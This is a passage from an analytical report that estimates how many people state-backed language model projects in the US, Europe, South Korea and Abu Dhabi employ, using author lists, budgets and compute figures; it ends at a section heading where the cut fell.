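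None of the leaders of AuroraGPT's training and post-training groups is on these lists. They may be working on the Genesis Mission elsewhere, but their absence fits ModCon's role, which is to support teams that build specialised models, not to train a general language model from scratch. According to the Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), there were 16 such teams by May 2026, working on subjects such as nuclear reactors, fusion, the power grid and critical minerals. One scientist, Salman Habib, leads two of them.

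The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a total of 297 projects in the wider programme's first year. Thousands of people may work on them, but that number would not show how large a model training team is, because many of the projects use AI to answer a scientific question.

### Relying on companies for general models

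The national laboratories now get most of their general-purpose language models from outside. In 2025 Argonne's service for running models offered about 30, four of which were versions of AuroraGPT. The others came from developers such as Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba. ModCon's agent team ran Meta's Llama 3.3 on 2,048 nodes to show what Aurora could do.

Laboratory scientists also use closed commercial models. In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems, with OpenAI staff in the rooms. According to Thakur, one aim was to help the two companies improve their models. The Genesis Mission has since published a set of instructions that help AI agents do scientific work on the Department of Energy's website *Transformational AI and Data*. The developers wrote them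 for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but other tools can use them. On the same website, ModCon defines its task as research that "the commercial market is unlikely to supply".

Eleven companies also committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is 80 times ModCon's award, though the companies set the value of their own credits. A few months earlier, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, an American start-up, would provide models to the national laboratories. Reflection builds open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

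In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science, beginning with Genesis-Science-1. A company, Arcee AI, is building this first model. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) states that the company found the computing power and is responsible for both training and post-training. Scientists at the national laboratories contribute reviewed scientific material, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). If Arcee is also bearing most of the cost, the model may not count as state-backed.

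This arrangement changes who counts as part of the team. For AuroraGPT, Argonne employed most of the people who prepared the data, wrote the training software and monitored the runs. For Genesis-Science-1, the core team is at Arcee, and the government's contributors are mainly specialists in physics, chemistry or biology who review material alongside their usual research. There could be hundreds of them, and none would need to know how to pretrain a model. When the laboratories download a finished model, the state needs people to run, test and perhaps adapt it, but no pretraining team. Argonne keeps the downloaded parameters on its own computers, so it could continue using those models even if their developers stopped cooperating.

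The United States can do this because many of the leading developers are American companies willing to work with its government. A state without such companies could download open models, but it would have to hire its own trainers or a foreign contractor, as Abu Dhabi did, to get a strong model that nobody else had.

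## European public models

The American national laboratories can get general-purpose models from American companies. Europe has far fewer companies that develop them, and several European governments have instead paid universities and supercomputing centres to train models. The best-documented case is Apertus, the Swiss model. Its technical report lists 102 people, about seven times as many as the 14 on the Falcon paper, although the larger Apertus model took less than twice as much compute as Falcon-180B. Only a small share of the 102 ran the training. Most of the others are listed because of how universities staff projects and credit work.

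### The 102 names on the Apertus report

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list a 17-person core team, 70 other contributors, 12 advisers and three project leads. An appendix shows who worked in each of five areas. They trained the larger of their two models, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips.

| Area of work | People | Members of the core team |
|---|---|---|
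| Pretraining | 12 | 8 |
| Pretraining data | 25 | 5 |
| Post-training | 35 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 19 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 0 |
| Sum of the five lists | 107 | 27 |

The lists contain 107 entries but only 89 different people, because twelve people appear twice and three (Negar Foroutan, Dhia Garbaya and Matin Ansaripour) appear three times. The three leads and the ten advisers who have no other role bring the total to 102.

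The pretraining and infrastructure groups do not overlap and together have 28 people. Another 21 people prepared training data, four of whom also helped with post-training or evaluation. The remaining 40, nearly two-fifths of the people on the list, worked only on post-training or evaluation.

The core team is a poor measure of who was essential to the project. It includes eight people from post-training and none from infrastructure, although a training run on 4,096 chips would soon have stopped without the infrastructure group.

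Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't give anyone's hours. If the core members spent three-quarters to all of their time on Apertus, the other contributors a tenth to three-tenths, and the leads a third to a half, the total would be 21 to 40 full-time equivalents for each year of work. These shares are assumptions, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 70 contributors, whose work may have ranged from supplying a single dataset to spending six months on the model.

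### The supercomputing centre's staff

Fifteen of the 16 people in the infrastructure group work for CSCS, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. If the Swiss team had rented its chips from a cloud company, as Falcon's team did, its list might well have been 15 names shorter for the same amount of work.

Besides replacing broken parts, the centre's engineers measured how the training software used the network, storage and memory, and tuned each of them before the main runs for the second version of the model (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). At one point training on 256 nodes slowed to about a tenth of its normal speed, but only when it restarted from a saved copy. The engineers traced the fault to a limit in the network software. They also wrote a tool that tests every node before a job begins, similar to the check that Falcon's engineers had to write.

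Sharing a public machine created extra work. For about two weeks another project needed all of Alps, the centre's supercomputer, and Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. The three main pretraining stages of the 70-billion-parameter model took 734 hours, split into 101 runs averaging about seven hours each, because faults and the machine's schedule interrupted them. Restarts can be largely automatic, but someone has to deal with the ones that fail.

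The team downloaded images for the new model from a very large number of websites, a few of which were on security blacklists. The requests set off the centre's alarms, and internet providers eventually blocked an address shared with other users of Alps, which caused trouble for scientists outside the project. The team stopped downloading until it had built a filter with the centre's network and security staff.

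These 15 people also serve the centre's other users, so together they may amount to only a few full-time equivalents. But the list probably misses some colleagues. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite a paper on how the centre adapted its services for machine learning, and four of the paper's 13 authors are not on the Apertus list. The list also omits the engineers at HPE, the supplier of the machine's network, who corrected a fault during the first training campaign.

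### Apertus 1.5: more people, less pretraining

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The new models can interpret images and sound as well as text. The team continued training the 2025 models, with about 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one and 4 trillion for the smaller. By the formula, this took about a seventh of the compute used for the original pair, but the list of names grew by more than a quarter.

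| Group | Apertus, 2025 | Apertus 1.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 17 | 23 |
| Other contributors | 70 | 94 |
| Advisers | 12 | 11 |
| Leads | 3 | 3 |
| All names | 102 | 131 |
| Pretraining | 12 | 7 |
| Data (2026: data and compliance) | 25 | 9 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 15 |

The last three rows are work groups and overlap with the rows above them. The pretraining group shrank, probably because the team kept the original design. The data group shrank too, although separate groups now handled images, maps and Swiss German speech.

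Most of the growth was in post-training. Thirty people built what the team calls "gyms" and other practice environments, which give the model tasks in areas such as programming, reasoning and tool use and score its answers automatically. Only four of the 30 were in the core team. This division of work suits a university because a student can build one set of exercises without understanding the rest of the system.

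Most of the computer time also went to work outside the logged pretraining runs. CSCS allocated 9 million GPU-hours to the project (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and those runs used about 2 million. The rest covers work such as post-training, tests and small experiments. An estimate of the project's size based only on its final pretraining run would miss most of the staff's work and the computer time.

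Together, the two versions name 189 people, only 44 of whom appear on both lists. The 2026 list includes 13 of the 15 CSCS staff from the 2025 list, but only 22 of the 74 core members and contributors from universities and other research institutes. Six of the original 17 core members are still in the core team, and two others have become ordinary contributors. A few of the missing people may have helped again without credit, but the difference between the two groups is what one would expect if permanent staff ran the computer and mostly temporary researchers built the model.

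Because of this turnover, counting everyone named across two releases gives a misleading total of 189 people, more than the project needed at any one time.

### OpenEuroLLM: 20 organisations and €37.4 million

All 17 members of the original Apertus core team were at EPFL or ETH Zurich, and they trained Apertus on one machine. OpenEuroLLM, a European Union project to build open models for all the official EU languages, spreads its work much more widely, across partners that include universities, research institutes, supercomputing centres and companies. It began on 1 February 2025. Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates it with Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company Silo AI.

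heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* puts the budget at €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU, and the number of partners at 20. Even the number of partners depends on the list. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, an EU web page, lists 19, while the project's own site also shows the University of Helsinki and a company called Elda.

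EU grant agreements usually set out the planned labour in person-months, which would settle the question of staff. OpenEuroLLM's partners do not appear to have published theirs, so the budget is the best available guide. Sarlin said that the money is mostly for people, because public supercomputers should supply most of the computing, according to Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* (2025). The estimate is then simple:

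full-time equivalents = budget × share spent on staff ÷ yearly cost of one full-time person

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget spent on staff | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Yearly cost of one full-time person, with overheads | €120,000 | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| Full-time equivalents over the whole project | 218 | 299 | 421 |
| Average at any time, if it lasts three years | 73 | 100 | 140 |

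The shares, salary costs and project length are assumptions, not figures from the project. Hajič has said only that the work will end in 2028. If it ran until December 2028, the averages in the last row would fall by almost a quarter.

The estimate is equivalent to about 100 full-time staff, or only five per partner. Many people would divide their time between projects, so the number involved could easily be twice as high. The estimate covers everyone the budget pays for, including people who collect data, write tests, manage the grant and organise events, so it isn't comparable with Falcon's three pretraining engineers.

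The true staff figure could be higher or lower than this estimate. The partners have to find the €16.8 million that the EU does not pay, and some may do so by counting the time of existing employees, in which case the project would have created fewer new jobs than its budget suggests. Hajič (2025), in the slides *OpenEuroLLM*, describes two related projects, one to adapt language models for practical uses and another to coordinate the work, and gives a total of about €80 million for all three. Using that total would double the staff estimate by including people who may never train a model.

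### A year of small models

According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, one of the partners, the consortium spent its first year mainly on preparation. It built software for training and testing models on several European supercomputers, so it would not depend on one. It also drew up a shared catalogue of training data and put copies of the datasets on some of the machines, so each partner did not have to download and store its own.

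The models it trained were small. One set, with 2 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens per model, served as a baseline for comparing languages. The researchers used another set, with the same number of parameters but 4 trillion training tokens per model, to find out how much of each language to include. By the formula, one of these larger runs took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a little more than half of what AuroraGPT-7B needed.

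LAION, an outside non-profit, helped to produce a dataset of openly licensed text, and HPLT, a related EU project, worked on the baseline models. The first-year results therefore came from more people than those the 20 partners employed on the grant, though nobody seems to have said how many.

Computing time was the main shortage. Five public supercomputing centres are partners, but the project still had to apply for computing time through the usual competitions, according to Hajič's slides. In December 2025, more than ten months after the project started, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers. Even then, Hajič named "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a significant remaining problem.

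The Swiss figures show why 10 million hours may not be enough. The larger Apertus model processed about 750 tokens per second on each chip, so its 15 trillion tokens would have taken 5.6 million GPU-hours without any interruptions:

15 × 10^12 ÷ (750 × 3,600) ≈ 5.6 million GPU-hours

OpenEuroLLM's computing grant would thus be enough to train one model of that size, with some left over for experiments, if all its hours were on chips as fast as the Swiss ones. But some of the hours are on Leonardo, an Italian machine that uses an older generation of chips. The grant also has to cover small test models and any failed runs.

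OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude, on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes an experimental model with 9.1 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's chips. Training took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the larger Apertus model's compute. The consortium used the published structure of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, which saved some design work. It had not yet done any post-training.

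### Whether many partners slow the work

The size of the consortium drew criticism as soon as the project began. Anastasia Stasenko, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, doubted that "sprawling consortia of 20+ organizations" could be as focused as one company. She argued that Europe's successes had come from small teams such as Mistral AI and LightOn, which bear the consequences of their own choices. André Martins, who helped lead an existing EU-funded project with the confusingly similar name EuroLLM, complained about duplication, since the two projects were meant to cover largely the same languages.

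Hajič replied that joint projects have advantages over a single company because they combine academic expertise with companies' focus. Most of the partners had already worked together on HPLT, so they started with data, tools and experience. Sarlin thought the budget was ample for a project that only had to build models, not a consumer product. Twenty partners also bring speakers of many languages and people experienced with several supercomputers, whom a small company would have to hire.

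A year later Hajič conceded part of the criticism. He called building a model within a large consortium "a challenging task" and gave special thanks to the "core partners", which suggests that a smaller group was doing much of the work.

The release dates support Stasenko to some extent. Hajič had expected a first version by the middle of 2026, and Prelude came out about five months later. The Swiss had released a much larger model in September 2025. But they also had a large reservation on their national machine, while OpenEuroLLM waited most of a year for its main grant of computing time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of many partners from the effect of too few chips.

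EuroLLM had only nine partners, so it offers some evidence about whether OpenEuroLLM's larger number of partners caused its late start on large models. EuroLLM released its first model in September 2024 and a 9-billion-parameter one that December. In a set of slides, its researchers report delays, including hardware faults, long queues and a six-month wait for a decision on computing time. The smaller consortium evidently also faced a shortage of computing time, so that shortage is at least as good an explanation for OpenEuroLLM's late start as the number of partners.

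LightOn also complicates Stasenko's argument. She uses it as one of her examples of a focused company, but it is a partner in OpenEuroLLM, and its engineers ran Falcon's pretraining for a state institute. A small team can work quickly inside a large programme if it has the authority to make technical decisions and a computer to train on, and the number of organisations on the grant does not show whether it has either.

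### BLOOM and the other national models

BLOOM, released in 2022, has the longest author list, with about 390 names in the full list printed in Hernández-Cano and colleagues' bibliography. It came out of BigScience, an international research workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated. France provided the computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, which makes BLOOM at least partly state-backed.

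Very few of those people ran the training. Hugging Face says it assigned somewhat more than half a dozen full-time employees to prepare and run it, with help from engineers at Microsoft, Nvidia and the French computing centre. Other participants chose texts in dozens of languages, wrote and tested prompts, studied the model's social effects or drafted its licence. BLOOM has the longest list in this group of models, but its training run was one of the smaller ones. It had 176 billion parameters but trained on only about 366 billion tokens, so by the formula it took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what Falcon-180B used.

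The BLOOM paper lists several people who later worked on other public model projects. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow were two of the three people who ran Falcon's pretraining, Sampo Pyysalo is now a technical lead of OpenEuroLLM, and María Grandury worked on Apertus. An old author list is a good place to start looking for people in Europe who can train a large model, though its length is little guide to how many people a new model would need.

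EuroLLM's author list is much shorter. Xu and colleagues list 15 authors and "et al." when citing the technical report on its 9-billion-parameter model, so the report has at least 16. The project had 1.68 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* announces a later model with 22 billion parameters and quotes Martins on teamwork in data filtering, pretraining, adaptation to long texts and post-training.

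Research institutes and universities often run national programmes. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads Spain's ALIA. In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO is building GPT-NL with the national forensic institute and SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities. A group of Polish universities and research institutes developed PLLuM. The names of these institutions identify the staff's employers, but not how many people work on the models.

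Adding the programmes' team sizes together could also count some people twice. The Barcelona centre and SURF are partners in OpenEuroLLM, and the same engineer may work on a national model and a European one at the same time. A total for Europe's public model builders would need to count named individuals rather than add up project teams.

### Why the author lists are so long

Students and short contracts are a large part of why the list of names is long. A company can employ one engineer for several years, while a university may have a master's student for six months. Raphael Kreft, a core member of the Apertus 1.5 team, wrote a master's thesis at ETH Zurich on whether a model learns more from captioned pictures if it is first trained on pictures alone. His results informed the design of the new training process. When students like him graduate, others take over, so the list grows without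 any new permanent posts.

Academic credit also lengthens author lists. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so a project that relies on people with other duties has to offer them authorship. Listing every helper does almost no harm and avoids the serious mistake of leaving someone out. Companies have less reason to list so many people, since they can pay their staff and suppliers without naming them.

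The Apertus researchers also published parts of the work separately. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 20 related papers on subjects such as optimisers, memorisation and handling many languages. Matteo Pagliardini, who is in the pretraining group but not the core team, was the lead author of the paper on the optimiser that Apertus uses. Some contributors may be on the main list chiefly because the model uses their method, which would be a fair reason for authorship but would make the list an unreliable count of the people who worked on the training run.

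Covering many languages adds less work than the number of languages might suggest. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, but nearly all of it came from a public dataset that other researchers had already sorted. The language work focused on a few languages with little usable material. Six people from a Swiss university of applied sciences prepared recordings of Swiss German for Apertus 1.5. Jannis Vamvas of the University of Zurich worked on Romansh, a Swiss national language with several written varieties, and bilingual volunteers scored the model's translations.

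Public institutions also do legal work that a secret programme could skip. The Apertus team removed web pages whose owners had told AI companies not to collect them, and applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to copies of the web going back to 2013. This cut the main English dataset from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens. Two of the 12 advisers, David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, came from the law firm Vischer and had written a paper on training models under Swiss law. For Apertus 1.5, the team recorded the licence of every dataset and prepared two documents for the EU's rules on AI. Company lawyers do similar work, but companies rarely list them as authors on technical reports.

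Because the project is open, people outside the team also contribute. About 50 engineers and other experts from 15 organisations tested Apertus 1.5 in the month before its release and found faults that the team had missed. Most of them are not among the 131 names. People who are not listed also did much of the Romansh work. The paper presenting a translation test for the language has 17 authors, and only Vamvas is on either Apertus list.

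## State-sponsored models in Asia and the Gulf

South Korea provides the clearest evidence of how many people a company uses to build a state-commissioned model, because the government set several companies the same task. The lists of names these companies published in 2026 range from 43 to 124 people.

Other state-backed developers in Asia and the Gulf include Saudi Arabia's Humain, Japan's LLM-jp, India's BharatGen and China's Shanghai AI Laboratory. Unlike the Korean teams, which shared a sponsor, timetable and set of tests, these developers had different goals, budgets and deadlines, so differences in their team sizes could have many causes.

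### South Korea's contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the contest, called the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. It pays the teams through a public agency, helps them get chips, and eliminates some after each round. A company leads each team and brings in partners. LG AI Research, the telephone company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage published reports on their first models in January 2026. Another start-up, Motif Technologies, joined later through an extra call for applicants, according to 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*.

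The table covers four models whose reports include both a list of names and enough detail to estimate compute. The figures come from *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). All four models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the compute column is based on that number rather than the total.

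| Model and developer | Date | Parameters (all / used per token) | Pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOP) | People named | Whom the list covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE, LG | January 2026 | 236 / 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 65 | 17 core, 48 other contributors |
| A.X K1, SK Telecom | January 2026 | 519 / 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 60 | 25 core, 35 other contributors |
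| Solar Open 2, Upstage | July 2026 | 250 / 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 52 | 39 core, 13 others, mostly academics; partners listed separately |
| A.X K2, SK Telecom | August 2026 | 688 / 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 43 | Everyone, sorted by job |

Each of these models used between three-tenths and about half as much compute as Falcon-180B, but its report names three to five times as many people as the Falcon paper. Post-training accounts for part of the difference. The Falcon paper mostly left it to later work, but by 2026 it had become a large job. Upstage's engineers trained twelve specialist versions of Solar Open 2, each good at one kind of task, and then trained a single model to imitate all twelve. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same method with seven specialists. Developers have to design separate exercises and a separate way of scoring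 answers for each specialist.

Upstage and LG differ more in the size of their core teams than in their totals. Upstage counts 39 of its 52 people as core, while LG counts only 17 of 65. The companies probably defined "core" differently, since nothing else about the two models suggests that Upstage needed twice as many full-time engineers.

### A short deadline and a large team

SK Telecom developed A.X K1 in about four months. A short project can involve many people at once without using much labour over a year. If the 25 core members worked full-time for those four months and the other 35 gave a quarter to a half of their time, the total is 11 to 14 full-time equivalents:

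- low: (25 + 35 × 0.25) × 4/12 ≈ 11
- high: (25 + 35 × 0.5) × 4/12 ≈ 14

The same assumptions give 10 to 14 for K-EXAONE, if LG also had four months. Both results are close to the range for Falcon (7 to 13), although the Korean lists are more than four times as long. The shares of working time are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for 60 listed people to amount to 60 full-time equivalents.

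These estimates leave out work that the companies had already done. SK Telecom used its own earlier models to extract text from PDF files, rewrite Korean web pages and grade documents by quality. A new institute without such tools would need more time, more people or perhaps both.

The planners at SK Telecom worked backwards from the calendar. They expected to have 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days and assumed that each would perform 384 trillion operations a second, which gave them their compute budget:

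1,024 × 3.84 × 10^14 × 75 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

They then chose a model size and an amount of text that would fit. The formula gives 2.0 × 10^24 for the finished model, about a fifth below the budget, a reasonable margin for interruptions. The engineers later enlarged the cluster to 1,536 chips.

The company planned to train A.X K2 on 512 B200 chips for about 70 days. Processing 8.2 trillion tokens in that time would require each chip to average about 520 trillion operations a second. That is a third more than the planners had assumed for the H200, which is quite plausible because the B200 is faster. The 512 chips have the computing power of roughly 1,200 H100s, which is a small cluster by 2026 standards.

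Only two of the 43 people on the A.X K2 list worked on computing infrastructure. The Swiss supercomputing centre had 15 people on the first Apertus list, for a cluster with up to eight times as many chips. Some of the gap must come from the difference in cluster size, and some probably comes from SK Telecom's report leaving out the data-centre technicians who look after its machines.

### Two companies' second models

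Between January and August, the number of people named in SK Telecom's model reports fell from 60 to 43, while the model grew by a third. The team would have saved labour by keeping the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and most of its data tools. It would also have saved labour by dropping a part of the old design that the new one had made unnecessary. But the company switched from listing core members and contributors to listing people by job, so some of the 17 missing people may have worked on the new model without being named.

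LG's list, by contrast, grew to 124 authors in *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), nearly twice as many as in January. The names are in alphabetical order, but the order restarts after the 34th. In the first report, it restarted where the core team ended. If the restart means the same thing here, the core team doubled from 17 to 34.

All 17 of the original core members are among those 34, and three people who were ordinary contributors in January have joined them. At least 46 of the 65 people on the first list worked on the second model. Apertus kept 44 of its 102 people, and only six of its 17 core members were still in the core a year later. Some of the contrast is due to the shorter interval between LG's two reports, which were seven months apart, and the rest is probably due to permanent jobs at LG.

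The list of people named in a company's report is a better guide to its actual team because employment there is stable. LG's two reports name at most 143 people in total, 19 more than the second report names by itself. The equivalent difference for Apertus was 58.

South Korea's contest also increased its national headcount, because the government was paying for several attempts at the same thing, partly to find out who was good at it. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage together named 219 people for their summer models, not counting Motif. A government that wanted only one model could have employed just one of these teams.

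### Team size and the results

The ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August 2026. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while Motif was eliminated "despite its strong showing on global benchmarks" (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Standard tests counted for 40 of the 100 points, a panel of ten experts for 35 and users for 25. The ministry published only the top score for each part. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), a report for the news site iNews24, lists those scores.

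| Part of the assessment | Points available | Highest score | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| International tests | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Korean agency's tests | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Expert panel | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| Heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| Members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

LG and SK Telecom each came first in two parts of the evaluation, although LG listed 124 names and SK Telecom listed 43. Upstage listed more names than SK Telecom but came first in none. First and fourth place were only 2.4 points apart out of 35 in the experts' scoring, and 4 out of 40 on the standard tests (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). The results give no sign that larger teams built better models, but three teams are too few to rule it out.

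Motif is the clearest exception to the idea that resources decide the outcome. Its model uses 13.2 billion parameters per token and trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which by the formula comes to 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than any model in the first table, yet Motif's model had the highest score on the international tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Motif Technologies reports 76.2%, while LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the download page for LG's model, gives 68.2%. The gap was much wider on a test of using a computer's command line, at 74.9% against 43.8%. Each company ran its own tests, possibly with different settings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points.

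Motif's team size would be useful to know for this reason. The bibliography of its report shows that an earlier and far smaller model had at least six authors.

Woohyung Lim, co-head of the institute and on both of its lists, explained LG's modest gains by saying that it had to enlarge its model before it could compete with the leading developers, according to 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. This is plausible, since a team that triples the size of its model has to spend much of its effort on keeping the training stable. It also means that some of the 124 people were preparing for the next model as much as improving this one.

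The three remaining teams will get more B200 chips, and the government will cut the number of teams to two. 박 (2026), *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, expects that decision in early 2027, while 헤럴드경제's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) puts it at the end of 2026. The last stage gives more weight to everyday use. Upstage, for example, plans to offer its model through Daum, a Korean web portal. The teams will therefore take on product staff, so headcounts from 2027 may be a less accurate measure of training staff than those from January 2026.

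### K2: 23 people and 48 places

K2 comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a public university in Abu Dhabi. *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists 38 people: 23 core contributors, sorted by job, and 15 others. The list looks more like Falcon's than like those of the European universities.

| Job | Core contributors |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 12 |
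| Data for a later stage of training | 7 |
| Training and infrastructure | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 8 |
| Evaluation | 9 |
| Project management | 2 |
| Design and leadership | 2 |
| Sum of the lists | 48 |

Seventeen of the 23 had more than one role. Linghao Jin, for instance, worked on both sets of data, as well as on training and evaluation. Zhengzhong Liu also had four roles, including leadership. Of the eight people in training and infrastructure, only Guowei He and Hongyi Wang had no other role.

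Fifteen of the 23 prepared data, as did 20 of the 43 people on SK Telecom's A.X K2 list and seven of the 14 at Falcon. In each case, at least as many people worked on data as on any other single task. Data work is much easier to divide among people than work on the software that makes thousands of chips work together, since one person can clean computer code while another deals with books.

### What a team trains from scratch

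SK Telecom accurately describes A.X K1 and A.X K2 as trained from scratch, which means that their parameters started with random values. The term applies only to the parameters, and the teams also used a great deal of other people's work for free.

English web pages supplied about 3.9 trillion unique tokens for A.X K2, and the largest source was a collection that Nvidia had cleaned and published. SK Telecom's own crawl of the Korean web supplied about 1.2 trillion. The company also took its code collection from Nvidia and copied part of the design of its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its 20 data workers could spend their time on Korean text, documents in awkward formats, and choosing the best half of a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens.

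Upstage relied heavily on text generated by other models. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 4.5 trillion tokens of this synthetic text, which Upstage produced using only open models because good Korean text is scarce. Synthetic text made up 60% of the main training mixture for Solar Open 2. Hiring people to write this text instead would require an impossibly large staff. A small team in 2026 therefore depends on open models even if it reuses none of their parameters.

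A developer can also reuse parameters from its own earlier model. Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters, 2.3% of the total, into Solar Open 2. They came from parts whose shape had not changed, such as the table that represents each token as a list of numbers. To measure the benefit, the engineers trained a slightly smaller test model twice, with and without the copied parameters. It reached a given error level after 12.6 billion tokens with them and 21.5 billion without.

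That 41% saving applies only to the very start of training, and the 9 billion tokens saved are less than a thousandth of the 12 trillion that Solar Open 2 trained on. The advantage grew during the test and may have kept growing afterwards, but the test was too short to show this. Someone also had to work out which parts would fit. It would be hard to argue from this that the copying let Upstage use fewer staff.

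LG reused far more. Its engineers enlarged K-EXAONE by adding layers and widening the existing ones, then continued training it. This saves computing because the enlarged model retains most of what the old one had learned. LG's list still nearly doubled, so this kind of reuse evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller team.

### Adapting a foreign model

A state can avoid most of pretraining by downloading an open model from abroad and training it further on its own language and tasks. Singapore's SEA-LION programme has done this with models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. *CHERRY* (2026), a paper about a family of three Korean models, calls adaptation the fastest route to a strong Korean model. Two of the three were adapted from existing models. The third was trained from scratch, and the developers were still evaluating it when they wrote the paper.

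The saving in compute is easy to estimate. Suppose a team downloads a model that uses 33 billion parameters per token, as A.X K1 does, and trains it on another 200 billion tokens of local text:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a fiftieth of what A.X K1 took. The 200 billion figure is invented. A more ambitious team might use several times as much but would still need far fewer chips or far less time than A.X K1 did.

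The saving in people is smaller. If the K2 team had started from somebody else's model and dropped all its work on pretraining data, later-stage data and the training run, 27 of the 48 places on its list would have gone. But only seven of the 23 core contributors worked solely on those jobs, so the other 16 would still have had work to do. They would have had less of it, so full-time equivalents would have fallen further than the number of contributors, and the team could probably have managed with fewer than 16 people.

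Even 27 places is too many to remove. Adapting a model to a new language requires text in that language, so some of the data work remains, and someone still has to run the chips for fine-tuning. The team can do without the rarest skill on the list, which is keeping a long pretraining run going on thousands of chips. Abu Dhabi relied on a French company for that skill when it trained Falcon. A state that adapts an existing model relies on the original developer, who need not know that the state is using the model.

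The *CHERRY* paper points out that an adapted model depends on another provider's parameters, tokenizer and release schedule, which is acceptable for many products but not for a country that wants to build and inspect every part itself. South Korea wanted that independence. Its expert panel checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence, and after the first round the ministry raised the points for independence and usefulness from 10 to 15. The Korean lists therefore show the team a government pays for when it insists on its own model. A government content with a good model in its own language could have had one with fewer people, none of whom needed experience running pretraining at this scale.

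## State teams and commercial labs compared

South Korea's companies named between 43 and 124 people for each of their 2026 models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, named about 590 for a model it released in September 2026. Training that model took only a little more compute than training Falcon-180B, whose paper has 14 authors, so compute can't explain the gap in team size. Some of the gap comes from counting rules, and most of the rest depends on which jobs each developer took on.

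### Twelve models in one table

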